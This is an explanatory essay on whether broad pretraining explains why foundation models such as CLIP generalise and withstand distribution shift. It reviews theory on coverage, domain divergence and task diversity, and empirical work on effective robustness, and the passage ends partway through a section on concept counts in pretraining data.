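# Does broad pretraining explain why foundation models generalise and withstand distribution shift?

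## The claim and the terms it uses

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once, on a large and varied dataset, and then put to many uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University. Their examples included GPT-3, which works on text, and CLIP, which works on images and captions.

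Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It usually needs no human labels because the exercises come from the data itself. For example, the model guesses the hidden word in "I like ___ sprouts". Adaptation is anything done afterwards to fit the model to a particular task, called a downstream task. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of that task, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts instructions or a few worked examples into the input. In-context learning means picking up a task from such examples. Zero-shot use means using a model on a task without giving it any training examples of that task.

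Suppose a phone app that names birds was trained on daylight photographs of garden birds at feeders. A user then points it at a gull in fog, or at a pencil drawing in an old field guide. Distribution shift is this difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The drawing also comes from a different domain, meaning a family of inputs that share a style or a source.

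An app trained only on those photographs may well fail on the drawing, but CLIP has a better chance of succeeding. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it to match images with their captions. The name refers to both the model and the training method. Someone using CLIP to name a bird zero-shot writes a caption for each candidate ("a photo of a robin"), and CLIP picks the best match. Much of the research uses open versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million web images with captions. Researchers can search that set, delete parts of it and train again, which makes CLIP unusually well suited to studying why broad pretraining helps.

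### The argument in steps

One answer is that little of what a foundation model meets is really new to it. As an argument, it runs:

1. A model fails in use to the extent that the inputs and tasks it meets there differ from those it met in training.
2. Pretraining on broad data and many tasks leaves little such difference.
3. So foundation models generalise to new tasks and withstand distribution shift.

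*Big Learning* (Cong and Zhao, 2022), which proposes unifying the ways people train foundation models, comes close to stating the claim in this form. It splits the second premise in two. *Data comprehensiveness* means that a huge collection of data, gathered with little human filtering, is probably close to the "true" distribution behind both training and use. *Task comprehensiveness* means that pretraining amounts to training on a great many tasks at once, so a downstream task probably resembles one of them.

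Task comprehensiveness depends on how tasks are counted. Cong and Zhao treat each choice of which words to show and which to guess as a separate task. Guessing the third word from the first two is one task, and guessing the first from the third is another. By that count, a three-word sentence yields 19 tasks, and the number more than triples with every extra word. GPT-style models train only on the left-to-right ones. All of these tasks involve filling gaps, and the argument depends on downstream tasks resembling them, as some clearly do. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, adding "My overall feeling was that the movie was..." to the end of a film review turns judging the review into guessing a missing word. But they note that GPT-3's accuracy changed with the wording of the added line, which suggests the resemblance can be weak.

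Cong and Zhao offer data comprehensiveness as "one reason" for the models' robustness, but they don't test it. Their computing budget limited them to small demonstrations. In one, they trained a model on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and had it complete fragments of faces from MetFaces, which come from museum artworks. The completions were fairly smooth, judged by eye. If that counts as withstanding a distribution shift, the model did so without broad training data.

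The Stanford report had made a more guarded case in 2021. In its section on robustness, Bommasani and colleagues argue that pretraining on large, diverse data is a general-purpose way to raise accuracy under shift, whereas most earlier remedies worked only for narrow kinds of shift. They point to CLIP, which matched a standard network on ordinary photographs and beat it by a wide margin on sketches. In their running example, a model for mapping poverty is pretrained on unlabelled satellite images from across the world, fine-tuned on labelled examples from Nigeria, and then used in Malawi, where labels are scarce. The pretraining data includes images of Malawi, though the fine-tuning data does not.

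The same section includes several warnings. If cows stand on grass throughout the training data, a model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and making the model larger won't by itself fix this. Facts change after data collection ends, a problem that the 2021 report raised and surveys still listed in 2024. CLIP did badly zero-shot on satellite images, and pretraining on everyday photographs did not substantially help large models with medical images. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a foundation model will extrapolate across a whole medium, such as all images.

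They also warn that more diverse data is not always better. For satellite images and some specialist text, continued pretraining on the specialist material improved results significantly. This weakens the case for broad pretraining as a method more than it weakens the argument above, because the second premise requires training data close to the eventual task. Broad pretraining is a way to get some of that data when nobody knows the task in advance, but a developer who does know the task can collect the right data directly.

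Zhai (2025) goes further on the second premise in *Contextures*, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral thesis on how pretraining works. He distinguishes two kinds of shift. In *domain generalization*, the model may be used on samples that lie entirely outside the training distribution. In *subpopulation shift*, every sample it is used on could have appeared in training, but the proportions differ. Zhai argues that studying subpopulation shift is enough for foundation models, because the pretraining set is so large that test samples missing from it are "very unlikely", and because people normally fine-tune a model before using it in a completely new setting.

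He offers no measurement for this. It is an assumption that sets the scope of one chapter, and the chapter is little comfort to anyone who wants the conclusion. Having granted that training covers everything in use, Zhai still finds generalisation under shift extremely hard. A model can do well on average and badly on a small group, and then use may consist mostly of that group. So even complete coverage, in the sense of nothing being absent, doesn't deliver robustness; the proportions matter too. (Zhai analyses a predictor trained on one distribution and tested on another, which he calls an easier problem than the full path from pretraining to use.)

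*A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the matching claim about tasks, that greater task diversity in pretraining exposes a model to more types of problem and so makes it more adaptable to new ones. In one result it reviews, the error on unseen tasks shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. However, those unseen tasks are only new samples from the same distribution as the training tasks. The survey also reports theoretical work in which a simplified transformer (the network design behind most language models) performed well when the tasks changed but poorly when the inputs changed mildly.

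### Out of which distribution?

Test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data. The term only has meaning relative to a specific training set, and foundation models usually have at least two. If a model is pretrained on worldwide satellite images and then trained on labelled data from Nigeria, images from Malawi are OOD relative to the Nigerian data but not relative to the pretraining data.

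The standard image tests have the same problem. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-Sketch is a test made of sketches of the same kinds of object. Sketches are unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet, but LAION-400M contains many of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched for near duplicates and found that 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had one in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The pattern reverses for ImageNet's ordinary test photographs, of which 0.14% had a near duplicate in LAION-400M and 2.67% had one in ImageNet's training set. A good score on ImageNet-Sketch therefore means different things for models trained on the two datasets, even if papers label both results "OOD".

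Research on language has been no more careful. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review, treats shifts between pretraining and test data as a separate category and notes that studies of them often assume the shift without examining how the two datasets relate. Researchers could make the same mistake by assuming that a task is new to a model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a task may be unfamiliar to the user and still closely resemble material from pretraining.

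The boundaries of a domain can be vague even when the training set is specified. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ask whether "sketch" should include tattoos, or a small drawing on an object in an otherwise ordinary photograph. Anyone who wants to claim that a model wasn't trained on any sketches has to decide such cases first.

### Coverage and extrapolation

Suppose the bird app runs on a foundation model and correctly names the pencil-drawn robin. The *coverage explanation* is that the model's pretraining data already contained similar inputs and tasks, such as drawn robins or something very close to them. The *extrapolation explanation* is that training taught the model features or procedures that work on inputs unlike any in its training data. The features it learned for recognising robins would then work on a pencil drawing even if every robin in that data was a photograph.

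Both explanations can start from broad data, so they are easy to confuse. Varied data make it more likely that something in training resembles the test. They also make shortcuts unreliable, and so may lead a model to learn features that still work elsewhere. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) credits these models' success to their size and to the diversity and amount of their data, rather than to technical improvements. That claim is compatible with either explanation, so showing that data matter, or even that they matter most, doesn't decide between the two.

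Removing data might show whether the advantage of broad pretraining comes from coverage or extrapolation. Researchers could remove whatever resembles the test from the pretraining set, train a model from scratch on the rest, and compare it with a model whose training set lost the same number of items at random, since having less data could itself lower accuracy. If coverage explains the whole advantage, accuracy on the shifted test should fall to roughly that of a model that never had the broad data, whereas most of the advantage should remain if extrapolation explains it.

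It is hard to decide what "resembles" covers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed only the training images that were closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet was, and CLIP's performance fell only slightly. Their method could remove a sketch of a dog but leave sketches of cats and other animals. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a much deeper cut, which removed sketches and other renditions and left about 57 million natural images. CLIP trained on those images generalised across domains far less well. The two results are compatible, because a model might learn from sketches of cats how drawing changes an animal's appearance, learn from photographs what dogs look like, and combine the two to recognise a sketch of a dog.

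Whether that counts as coverage depends partly on the definition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a clear case of this, in which a small transformer succeeded on functions that had zero probability in its training. The proposed reason is that those functions were weighted sums of ones it had trained on. They lie outside the coverage by Zhai's test, which requires that training could have produced the sample, but inside it by a looser test that requires only that the components were present. Zhai's test is also hard to apply to real data, since a finite training set contains only a small part of what its source could have produced. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) lists a practical definition of this "support" as future work. A coverage explanation can't be refuted if its definition of similarity can be widened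 after each result, so that definition has to be fixed before the experiment.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents each task as a direction on a sphere and pretrains models on a cap of directions, which can be widened to cover the whole sphere. Given a task from outside the cap, a model might answer with the nearest task it trained on, which would be coverage alone. It might do better than that but perform best only when the cap covers the whole sphere. Or its performance could jump at some intermediate width, beyond which it handles every direction equally well. In this last case the model needs broad pretraining but also extrapolates, so the two explanations are less opposed than their names suggest.

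### Effective robustness

A model that is better at everything will also do better on the shifted test, so a higher score there doesn't by itself show robustness. *Effective robustness* removes this general advantage. Researchers plot many ordinary models' accuracy on the shifted test against their accuracy on the standard test and fit a line. A new model's effective robustness is its shifted accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its standard score.

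Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary models fall on a line where 60% on the standard test goes with 30% on the shifted test, and 80% goes with 60%. Each extra point on the standard test then goes with one and a half more on the shifted test, so a model scoring 70% on the standard test should score 45% on the shifted one. A new model scores 70% on the standard test and 62% on the shifted one.

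| Model | Standard test | Shifted test | Line predicts | Raw drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weaker | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30 points | 0 |
| Ordinary, stronger | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20 points | 0 |
| New | 70% | 62% | 45% | 8 points | 17 points |

The stronger ordinary model looks more robust than the weaker one when judged by the raw drop, even though both perform exactly as the line predicts. Bommasani and colleagues define effective robustness more loosely, as the gap between performance in and out of distribution, so their definition and the measure in the table can rank the same models differently.

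Mayilvahanan and colleagues apply the stricter measure to the CLIP model they trained after removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch. It scored 68.34% on ImageNet's standard test. On the line for ImageNet-trained models, that score corresponds to roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP model scored 44.78%, an effective robustness of about 31 points. They take this as a sign that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more generalisable features. They may be right, but the line describes models trained on ImageNet, which contains very little like a sketch, while this CLIP model's training set still contained sketches of other things.

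## What theory says about data coverage and task diversity

The argument for broad pretraining starts from the idea that a model fails to the extent that use differs from training. Learning theorists had a precise version of this long before foundation models. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered cases such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. The group's email is the source domain, and the new user's email is the target domain. They proved a limit on how badly the filter can do for the new user:

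> target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + joint error

(A further term allows for estimating the divergence from limited samples, and shrinks as the samples grow.)

*Source error* is the share of the group's email that the filter gets wrong. *Joint error* is the lowest sum of error rates on the two domains that any single filter can achieve. If the new user wants newsletters and the group marked them all as spam, no filter suits both, so the joint error is large even if everybody receives identical email. Having similar inputs in training isn't enough, because the right answers also have to agree.

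Any two filters of the kind being trained will disagree with each other on some fraction of source email and some fraction of target email. The *divergence* is twice the largest gap between those two fractions, over all possible pairs of filters. It ignores differences between the domains that don't affect any filter's output.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. A filter's error on the target is at most the best joint filter's error there plus the rate at which the two filters disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors.

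The bound can cover extrapolation because it doesn't require the two domains to overlap. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the divergence can be low even when some target inputs could never occur in the source. For example, robin detectors might look only at a bird's outline, and outlines might be equally varied in photographs and pencil drawings. Any two detectors would then disagree equally often on both, so the divergence would be zero even though no drawing is a photograph. If outlines are also enough to identify a robin, the bound guarantees that a detector trained only on photographs will work well on drawings.

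But the proof depends on restricting what information the detectors can use. A large network can tell drawings from photographs, so it could have become a detector that outputs "robin" for every drawing and no photograph, or one that never outputs "robin". These two detectors disagree on every drawing and agree on every photograph, so half the divergence equals 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. This is true even if training produced neither detector, because the divergence is a maximum over every model the network could have become.

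### How loose the bound is in practice

Even with simple models, the error guarantees are weak. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to sort Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, with clothing as the target domain. They estimated the divergence between domains by training another classifier to tell clothing reviews from those in the source domain, which needs no sentiment labels. For books and for DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing was well above one half, which by itself puts the error bound above the 50% error rate of flipping a coin. Their estimate was also a lower bound on the divergence, but a valid guarantee needs an upper bound.

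They had no estimate of the joint error. Measuring it requires labelled target data, and anyone with enough of that could train on it directly. They assumed the joint error was negligible for reviews, which is reasonable because "excellent" is praise whether the review is of a book or a coat. They also warn that their plots of the bound aren't "numerical proxies for the true error".

The plots had roughly the right shape. More distant source domains gave higher error, and when the researchers mixed source and target data, the weighting that minimised the bound also gave low error in the experiment. The theory was therefore much more useful for ranking options than for predicting an error rate.

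An extension to several sources comes closer to broad pretraining. One version measures the divergence between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources, which can be closer to the target than any single source is. For example, if a wildlife camera takes half its pictures by day and half by night, an equal mix of day and night pictures matches its output, but neither set alone does. This version requires that one model be able to do well on both the whole mixture and the target.

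The same theory also implies that source data from the wrong domain can reduce the error only to a certain level, and that enough target data can reduce it further. With values chosen to resemble the review experiment, under the formula it is better to ignore the source data, even an infinite amount of it, once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. This fits the advantage of specialist data for satellite images, described earlier.

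### The simplest coverage guarantee

Suppose now that pretraining did include the test domain, and that it made up a share *a* of the data. The model's average error over everything in pretraining is then a weighted average:

> average error = *a* × error in the test domain + (1 − *a*) × error on everything else

Error on everything else can't be below zero. Dropping that part and dividing by *a* gives:

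> error in the test domain ≤ average error ÷ *a*

This holds for any model, however it was trained. Take a model whose average error is 2%:

| Share of pretraining (*a*) | Guaranteed maximum error in the test domain | Average error needed to guarantee 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | 200%, so no guarantee | 0.2% |
| 0 | None | No average error is low enough |

If a domain makes up 1% of the data and the average error is above 1%, the model could get the entire domain wrong. The guarantee is informative only when the average error is smaller than the domain's share. It can't be improved without an assumption about where the errors fall, because a model might make all of its mistakes in one small domain. This arithmetic underlies Zhai's point that proportions matter even when nothing is missing.

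When the test domain's share of the pretraining data is zero, the average error puts no limit on the error in that domain. The model may still work there, as the robin detector that uses only outlines works on drawings without having trained on any. But the average error can't explain that success, or any accuracy that remains on a domain after researchers remove it from pretraining.

Even when a domain makes up a large enough share of the pretraining data, a low average pretraining error limits the error on that domain only under three conditions. The test images must resemble a random draw from that domain's part of pretraining. The average must be taken over the distribution the data came from, since a model may have memorised the examples it trained on. Both errors must also measure the same thing, which isn't the case for CLIP, where a low error at matching images to captions doesn't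 directly limit the error at naming birds.

### Diversity of tasks

New tasks need a different kind of theory, because a model can't perform a task correctly without information about what the task is. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) analyses a model that learns in two stages. It first trains on *t* tasks with *n* examples each, and learns a *representation*, a set of features, shared by all the tasks, that it computes from the input. It then receives *m* examples of a new task, keeps the features fixed, and learns only how to combine them.

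Their bound on the new task's excess error, meaning error above that of the best possible predictor, has roughly this form:

> (1/ν) × √((C(H) + *t* × C(F)) ÷ (*n* × *t*)) + √(C(F) ÷ *m*)

C(H) measures how complex the features may be, and C(F) measures the same for the final step that combines them. The large square root is the error from learning the features, and all the training data help to reduce it. The remaining term is the error from learning the new task, which depends only on the simple final step. With good features, a few examples may therefore be enough. Learning the task from scratch would mean learning the features from those same few examples as well.

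The number ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how diverse the training tasks are. Using learned features instead of the true ones can add to the loss on a task. If the training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse, the largest added loss on any new task under consideration is at most the average added loss on the training tasks divided by ν, plus a small constant ε. When ν is low, features that work well on the training tasks may still work very badly on a new one.

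Suppose, for example, that each task is a weighting of two features, a bird's shape and its colour. In this linear case, ν depends on how much weight the training tasks give to the direction they cover least. A hundred tasks split evenly between shape and colour give a ν of one half. With 99 shape tasks and one colour task, ν falls to one hundredth, and the error due to imperfect features becomes up to fifty times as large. With a hundred shape tasks, ν is zero. Tripuraneni and colleagues explain that training then gives no way to distinguish the true colour feature from a spurious one, so transfer to a task that needs colour is impossible.

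A large number of tasks does little by itself, since a thousand ways of filling gaps may all use the same few features. This is a problem for Cong and Zhao's claim of task comprehensiveness. However, the theory's guarantee includes a task that never came up in training, such as one that weights shape and colour equally, as long as both features did. This matches the looser test of coverage from the previous section.

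The guarantee is narrower in another of their examples, where each task applies its own rising curve to a single shared feature. It covers only new tasks whose curves lie close to a weighted average of the training tasks' curves.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, put the diversity of tasks and the coverage of inputs into one result. Their main case is linear, with inputs of *d* numbers that reduce to *k* useful features. They assume that the training tasks spread over all *k* directions, and their bound on excess error is roughly:

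> noise × (*k* × *d* ÷ (*c* × total training examples) + *k* ÷ new examples)

The constant *c* measures how well the training inputs cover the new task's inputs. For a constant fraction of the training tasks, the inputs must vary at least *c* times as much in every direction as the new task's inputs do.

Consider an invented example with 1,000 input numbers, 10 useful features, 100 new examples and a million pretraining examples spread over 100 tasks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning the new task alone gives an error of about 1,000 ÷ 100, or 10 times the noise. With pretraining and *c* = 1, the error falls to 0.11 times the noise. If *c* is 0.01, it is about 1.1 times the noise, and nearly all of it comes from poor coverage of the inputs. As *c* approaches zero, the guarantee disappears, much as it did with the share *a*.

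Earlier bounds treated tasks as random draws from a population of tasks. Du and colleagues explain that under this assumption alone, more examples per task can't substitute for more tasks. With added conditions on how the training tasks cover the new one, all the examples from those tasks help tighten the bound.

Both papers assume that one set of features serves every task, old and new, and that the kind of model being trained can express it. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution. Du and colleagues relax this assumption in the linear case, but keep it for general representations and neural networks. The neural network results therefore support the claim that foundation models generalise to new tasks, but provide almost no evidence on whether they withstand distribution shift.

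A similar definition of diversity works for in-context learning. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) includes a bound of this type. In its experiments, transfer could succeed with fairly few training tasks, and it worked better when the new task was closer to them. However diverse the training tasks were, transfer may still fail on a longer prompt if training included only short ones.

### A different meaning of "coverage"

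*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" to mean a property of the trained model, not the breadth of its training data. A language model has good coverage in this sense if it assigns enough probability to good answers.

Chen and colleagues study this because of Best-of-N, a method in which the model produces N answers and a scoring rule picks the best. The method fails if good answers are so improbable under the model that none appears in N attempts. They therefore define a *coverage profile* as the probability that an answer drawn from the data distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than in the data, so lower values are better. Suppose a correct proof has a probability of 10% in the data and 0.1% under the model, a ratio of 100. The proof counts as missed with 50 attempts but not with 1,000. They prove that Best-of-N can work when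 the model's coverage profile is good, and can't when it is poor.

Their main result is that ordinary next-word training tends to produce good coverage, and does so faster than it reduces cross-entropy, the average penalty that training minimises. Suppose one answer in a thousand is "yes" and the training set contains only "no". A model that copies the observed frequencies gives "yes" a probability of zero. Each "yes" then incurs an infinite penalty, which makes the expected penalty infinite, but the model's coverage fails on only one answer in a thousand. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers trained models on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the distance between the model's distribution and the data's kept falling.

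None of this supports the claim that pretraining data are broad enough. Chen and colleagues assume that the data cover the downstream task, and write that otherwise there is "little hope" of the model covering it. In their example, the data distribution produces a correct response 10% of the time. A coverage failure of ε relative to the data is divided by that share, as before, and becomes an error of 10ε on the task. Their theorems are about how a model inherits coverage from its data, so the coverage explanation still needs evidence that the data had it.

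### Rare tasks against common ones

With a fixed amount of data, more examples of unusual tasks mean fewer of the usual ones. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analyse this trade-off as a choice about the tails of the task distribution. If each task is a number and most tasks lie near zero, a heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces a task far from zero, while a light-tailed one, such as the normal distribution, almost never does. Six units from zero, for instance, a standard Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has about 360,000 times the density of a standard normal distribution.

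They split the error of in-context learning into two parts. One is *task selection*, which means identifying the task from the prompt. Heavy tails help with this, especially under distribution shift. One way to see why is to treat pretraining as setting the model's prior over tasks. A model trained on almost no extreme tasks then needs very strong evidence from the prompt to identify one.

They use *generalisation error* to mean the gap between the model's error on its training sample and its error on new tasks from the same distribution. Heavy tails widen this gap when data are scarce, because a few extreme tasks can dominate the sample. In the favourable case, their bound on the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training tasks. With heavier tails, this rate applies only if one accepts a larger chance that the bound fails.

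Azizian and Hasan tested the predictions on numerical problems, including random processes that drift back towards an average. For these processes, each task is defined by an average and a speed of return, and the model has to predict the next value from the previous ones. They report that the results match the predicted trade-off. The trade-off also fits earlier work on character recognition, where heavier tails helped in-context learning only up to a point. It implies that broader pretraining is less sample-efficient. A web-sized dataset may be large enough to make this loss small, but the theory doesn't specify how large the dataset must be for a language model.

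### Applying the theorems to web-scale models

Most of the assumptions behind these guarantees can't be checked for a real foundation model because they involve quantities that nobody can observe. The diversity parameter ν compares learned features with the true ones, which are unknown. The coverage profile depends on the exact probability of each answer under the data distribution, and Chen and colleagues note that it can't be estimated in general. Measuring the share *a* requires judgement calls, such as whether a photograph of a tattoo belongs with the sketches. Researchers can measure how much diversity is enough in small synthetic experiments, where they can count the tasks, but web text has no list of tasks to count.

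The assumption that tasks share features is even harder to check. Recognising robins and recognising gulls plausibly use the same features. It is much less clear whether translation, arithmetic and judging film reviews do. A model's success on all three doesn't prove it, because a large enough network could learn separate features for each.

The bounds can also be too large to be useful, even when they are correct and the model works well. In the version that Tripuraneni and colleagues give for deep networks, the term for learning the features includes a product of limits on the weights in each layer. If each of twenty layers has a limit of 2, that product alone is about a million.

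The broader theory of pretraining mostly sets distribution shift aside. Zhai keeps the data distribution fixed through the first five chapters of his thesis, though he writes that in practice it always changes between pretraining and the downstream task. The work on adapting to distribution shift that Fu and colleagues survey consists of generalisation bounds, and none of it analyses how the model changes during training. This is an important gap for the extrapolation explanation, because many networks could fit the same photographs, some using outlines and some using texture, and whether a model can recognise a drawing depends on which of these networks training produces.

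## Comparisons across many trained models

Researchers can't measure most of the quantities in those theorems, but they can test existing models. They collect a few hundred and look for outliers with high effective robustness, those well above the line that ordinary models form. If broad data is the cause, the outliers should be the models trained on the broadest data. The method takes little compute, but nobody assigned the training data at random, so a developer with a billion images may well also have a bigger network and a different training method.

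### The line and its outliers

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions added blur or noise to existing pictures, but seven were "natural" shifts, which use unmodified images. One was ImageNetV2, a new test set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Another was ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

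For the 78 models with standard training, the line accounted for essentially all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Better network designs raised accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test, but accuracy on the shifted test rose no more than the line predicted.

Among the more accurate models, the main outliers had far more training data. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. One model trained with 300 million Google images was 1.1 points above the line, but another trained on the same collection was 0.23 points below it. These are small effects for so much data. Taori and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as 1/32 of the full dataset, and found no change in effective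 robustness.

The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a test of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where models with extra data scored up to 29.1 points above the line. The coverage explanation predicts this difference, since huge image collections probably contain plenty of paintings, whereas ImageNetV2 closely resembles the ImageNet training data. But one model trained without the extra data, to resist deliberately misleading noise, scored 22.7 points above the line on ImageNet-R, so large gains there don't require extra data.

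*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to more than 3,000 trained models and to tasks such as classifying satellite images and identifying animals in wildlife photographs. On a remade test for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, a line fitted to the results of 1,060 models had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. Decades-old methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as modern networks.

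They also found shifts where standard accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy under shift. In one task, detecting tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can even make models with better standard accuracy do worse under shift. Effective robustness means little in such cases, because there is no reliable prediction for a model to exceed.

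Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why lines appear at all. Two classes are two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also displaces them in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to a right angle with the one a classifier relies on, so the displacement hardly affects it. Every linear classifier then obeys nearly the same rule:

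> Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If α ÷ γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% standard accuracy gets about 82% under shift. The rule assumes the classifier was trained without any information about the direction of displacement. Pretraining data could supply that information and raise a model's accuracy under shift above the line. The information wouldn't have to come from the test domain, so a result above the line is compatible with both coverage and extrapolation.

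Pretraining didn't always have that effect. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images became more accurate but stayed on the line, while those fine-tuned on the wildlife photographs left it. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's varied camera angles helped with unfamiliar wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. When they tested models on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, ImageNet models rose above the line, but two CLIP models did so only slightly. The narrower pretraining set therefore gave greater effective robustness on that shift.

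### CLIP's result in 2021

CLIP's gains on ImageNet's natural distribution shifts were much larger. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on seven of these shifts. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on them as on the standard ImageNet test. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

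A little of CLIP's effective robustness came from the way it names categories. An ImageNet model can only choose among ImageNet's categories, so researchers had to pool its scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver to recognise a "person" in one set of video frames. CLIP can use the word "person". Writing captions to suit each test raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large improvements on a few tests.

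Radford and colleagues then kept CLIP's features fixed and fitted a simple classifier to them using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly, with a loss of 2.8 points on sketches. Almost all the effective robustness disappeared. The pretraining data hadn't changed, so any robustness it provides also depends on how the model is used afterwards. Radford and colleagues listed the large and varied data, the captions, and the absence of any training on ImageNet as possible causes of the original gain in robustness, but did not claim to know the cause.

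Copies of test images in the training data explain very little of the models' robustness. A search for near duplicates across 35 test sets found a median overlap of 2.2%, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy on a test by more than 0.1 percentage points. This rules out sample contamination as the main cause, but not domain contamination, because a training set can contain many sketches without including any from the test set.

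Radford and colleagues leaned towards coverage as the explanation. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which is worse than logistic regression on raw pixels, and they found almost no similar images in its pretraining data. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalisation and instead relies on training data varied enough that everything will be in-distribution, which they called "a naive assumption".

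The comparison also favours CLIP, because ImageNet's standard test comes from the same source as the ImageNet models' training data, which raises their standard scores but not CLIP's. A line fitted to those models therefore predicts too low an accuracy for CLIP on shifted data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) proposes controlling for accuracy on several standard tests, chosen to cover all the models' training distributions, and finds that the gains of CLIP-like models shrink. Much of CLIP's lead may therefore come from differences in training data rather than from a general resistance to shift.

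### Four choices that came together

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) covers more than 200 image classifiers. By its definition, a model is robust if it scores at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shifts. Only three models qualified: CLIP's largest version and two similar models from Google, ALIGN and BASIC. The table compares them with two that did not qualify.

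| Model | Training images | Trained with captions | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept under natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | 6.6 billion | Yes | 85.7% | 97.3% |
| ALIGN | 1.8 billion | Yes | 76.4% | 98.2% |
| CLIP, large network | 400 million | Yes | 75.5% | 93.8% |
| CLIP, smaller network | 400 million | Yes | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| SEER | 1 billion | No | 85.8% | 67.8% |

All three robust models matched images with captions, used at least 400 million noisily labelled examples, had a large network, and trained long enough to become highly accurate. No model that lacked any of these was robust. The last condition is partly circular, because high accuracy is built into the definition of robustness, but the other three alone make the data's contribution hard to isolate. SEER was trained on more images than CLIP but kept much less of its accuracy. The smaller CLIP network was trained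 on the same data as the large one but kept 17 points less.

Another pair of models in the meta-analysis is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the quantity of data is what matters. CLIP with a ResNet-50 network, trained on 400 million images, kept 70.7% of its accuracy under distribution shift. An open version with the same kind of network, trained on about 12 million, kept 71.5%. The model trained on more data was far more accurate on ImageNet, though, at 59.8% against 36.0%.

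None of the models met the standard on artificial shifts such as blur and noise, where the large CLIP kept only 67.6%. These results are hard to attribute to data alone. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) points out that CLIP differs from typical models in its training objective, its dataset and its use of captions as labels, all at once.

### Counting concepts in the pretraining data

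Comparing whole models confounds the effect of training data with the effects of their other differences. Comparing concepts within one model is more direct, because the network and training method stay the same. If coverage explains success, a model should do better on the concepts that appear most often in its training data.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, including kinds of bird, aircraft models and activities such as blowing out candles. They searched five pretraining sets for each concept, counting an example only if the caption contained the concept's words and an automatic image tagger also found the concept in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators.

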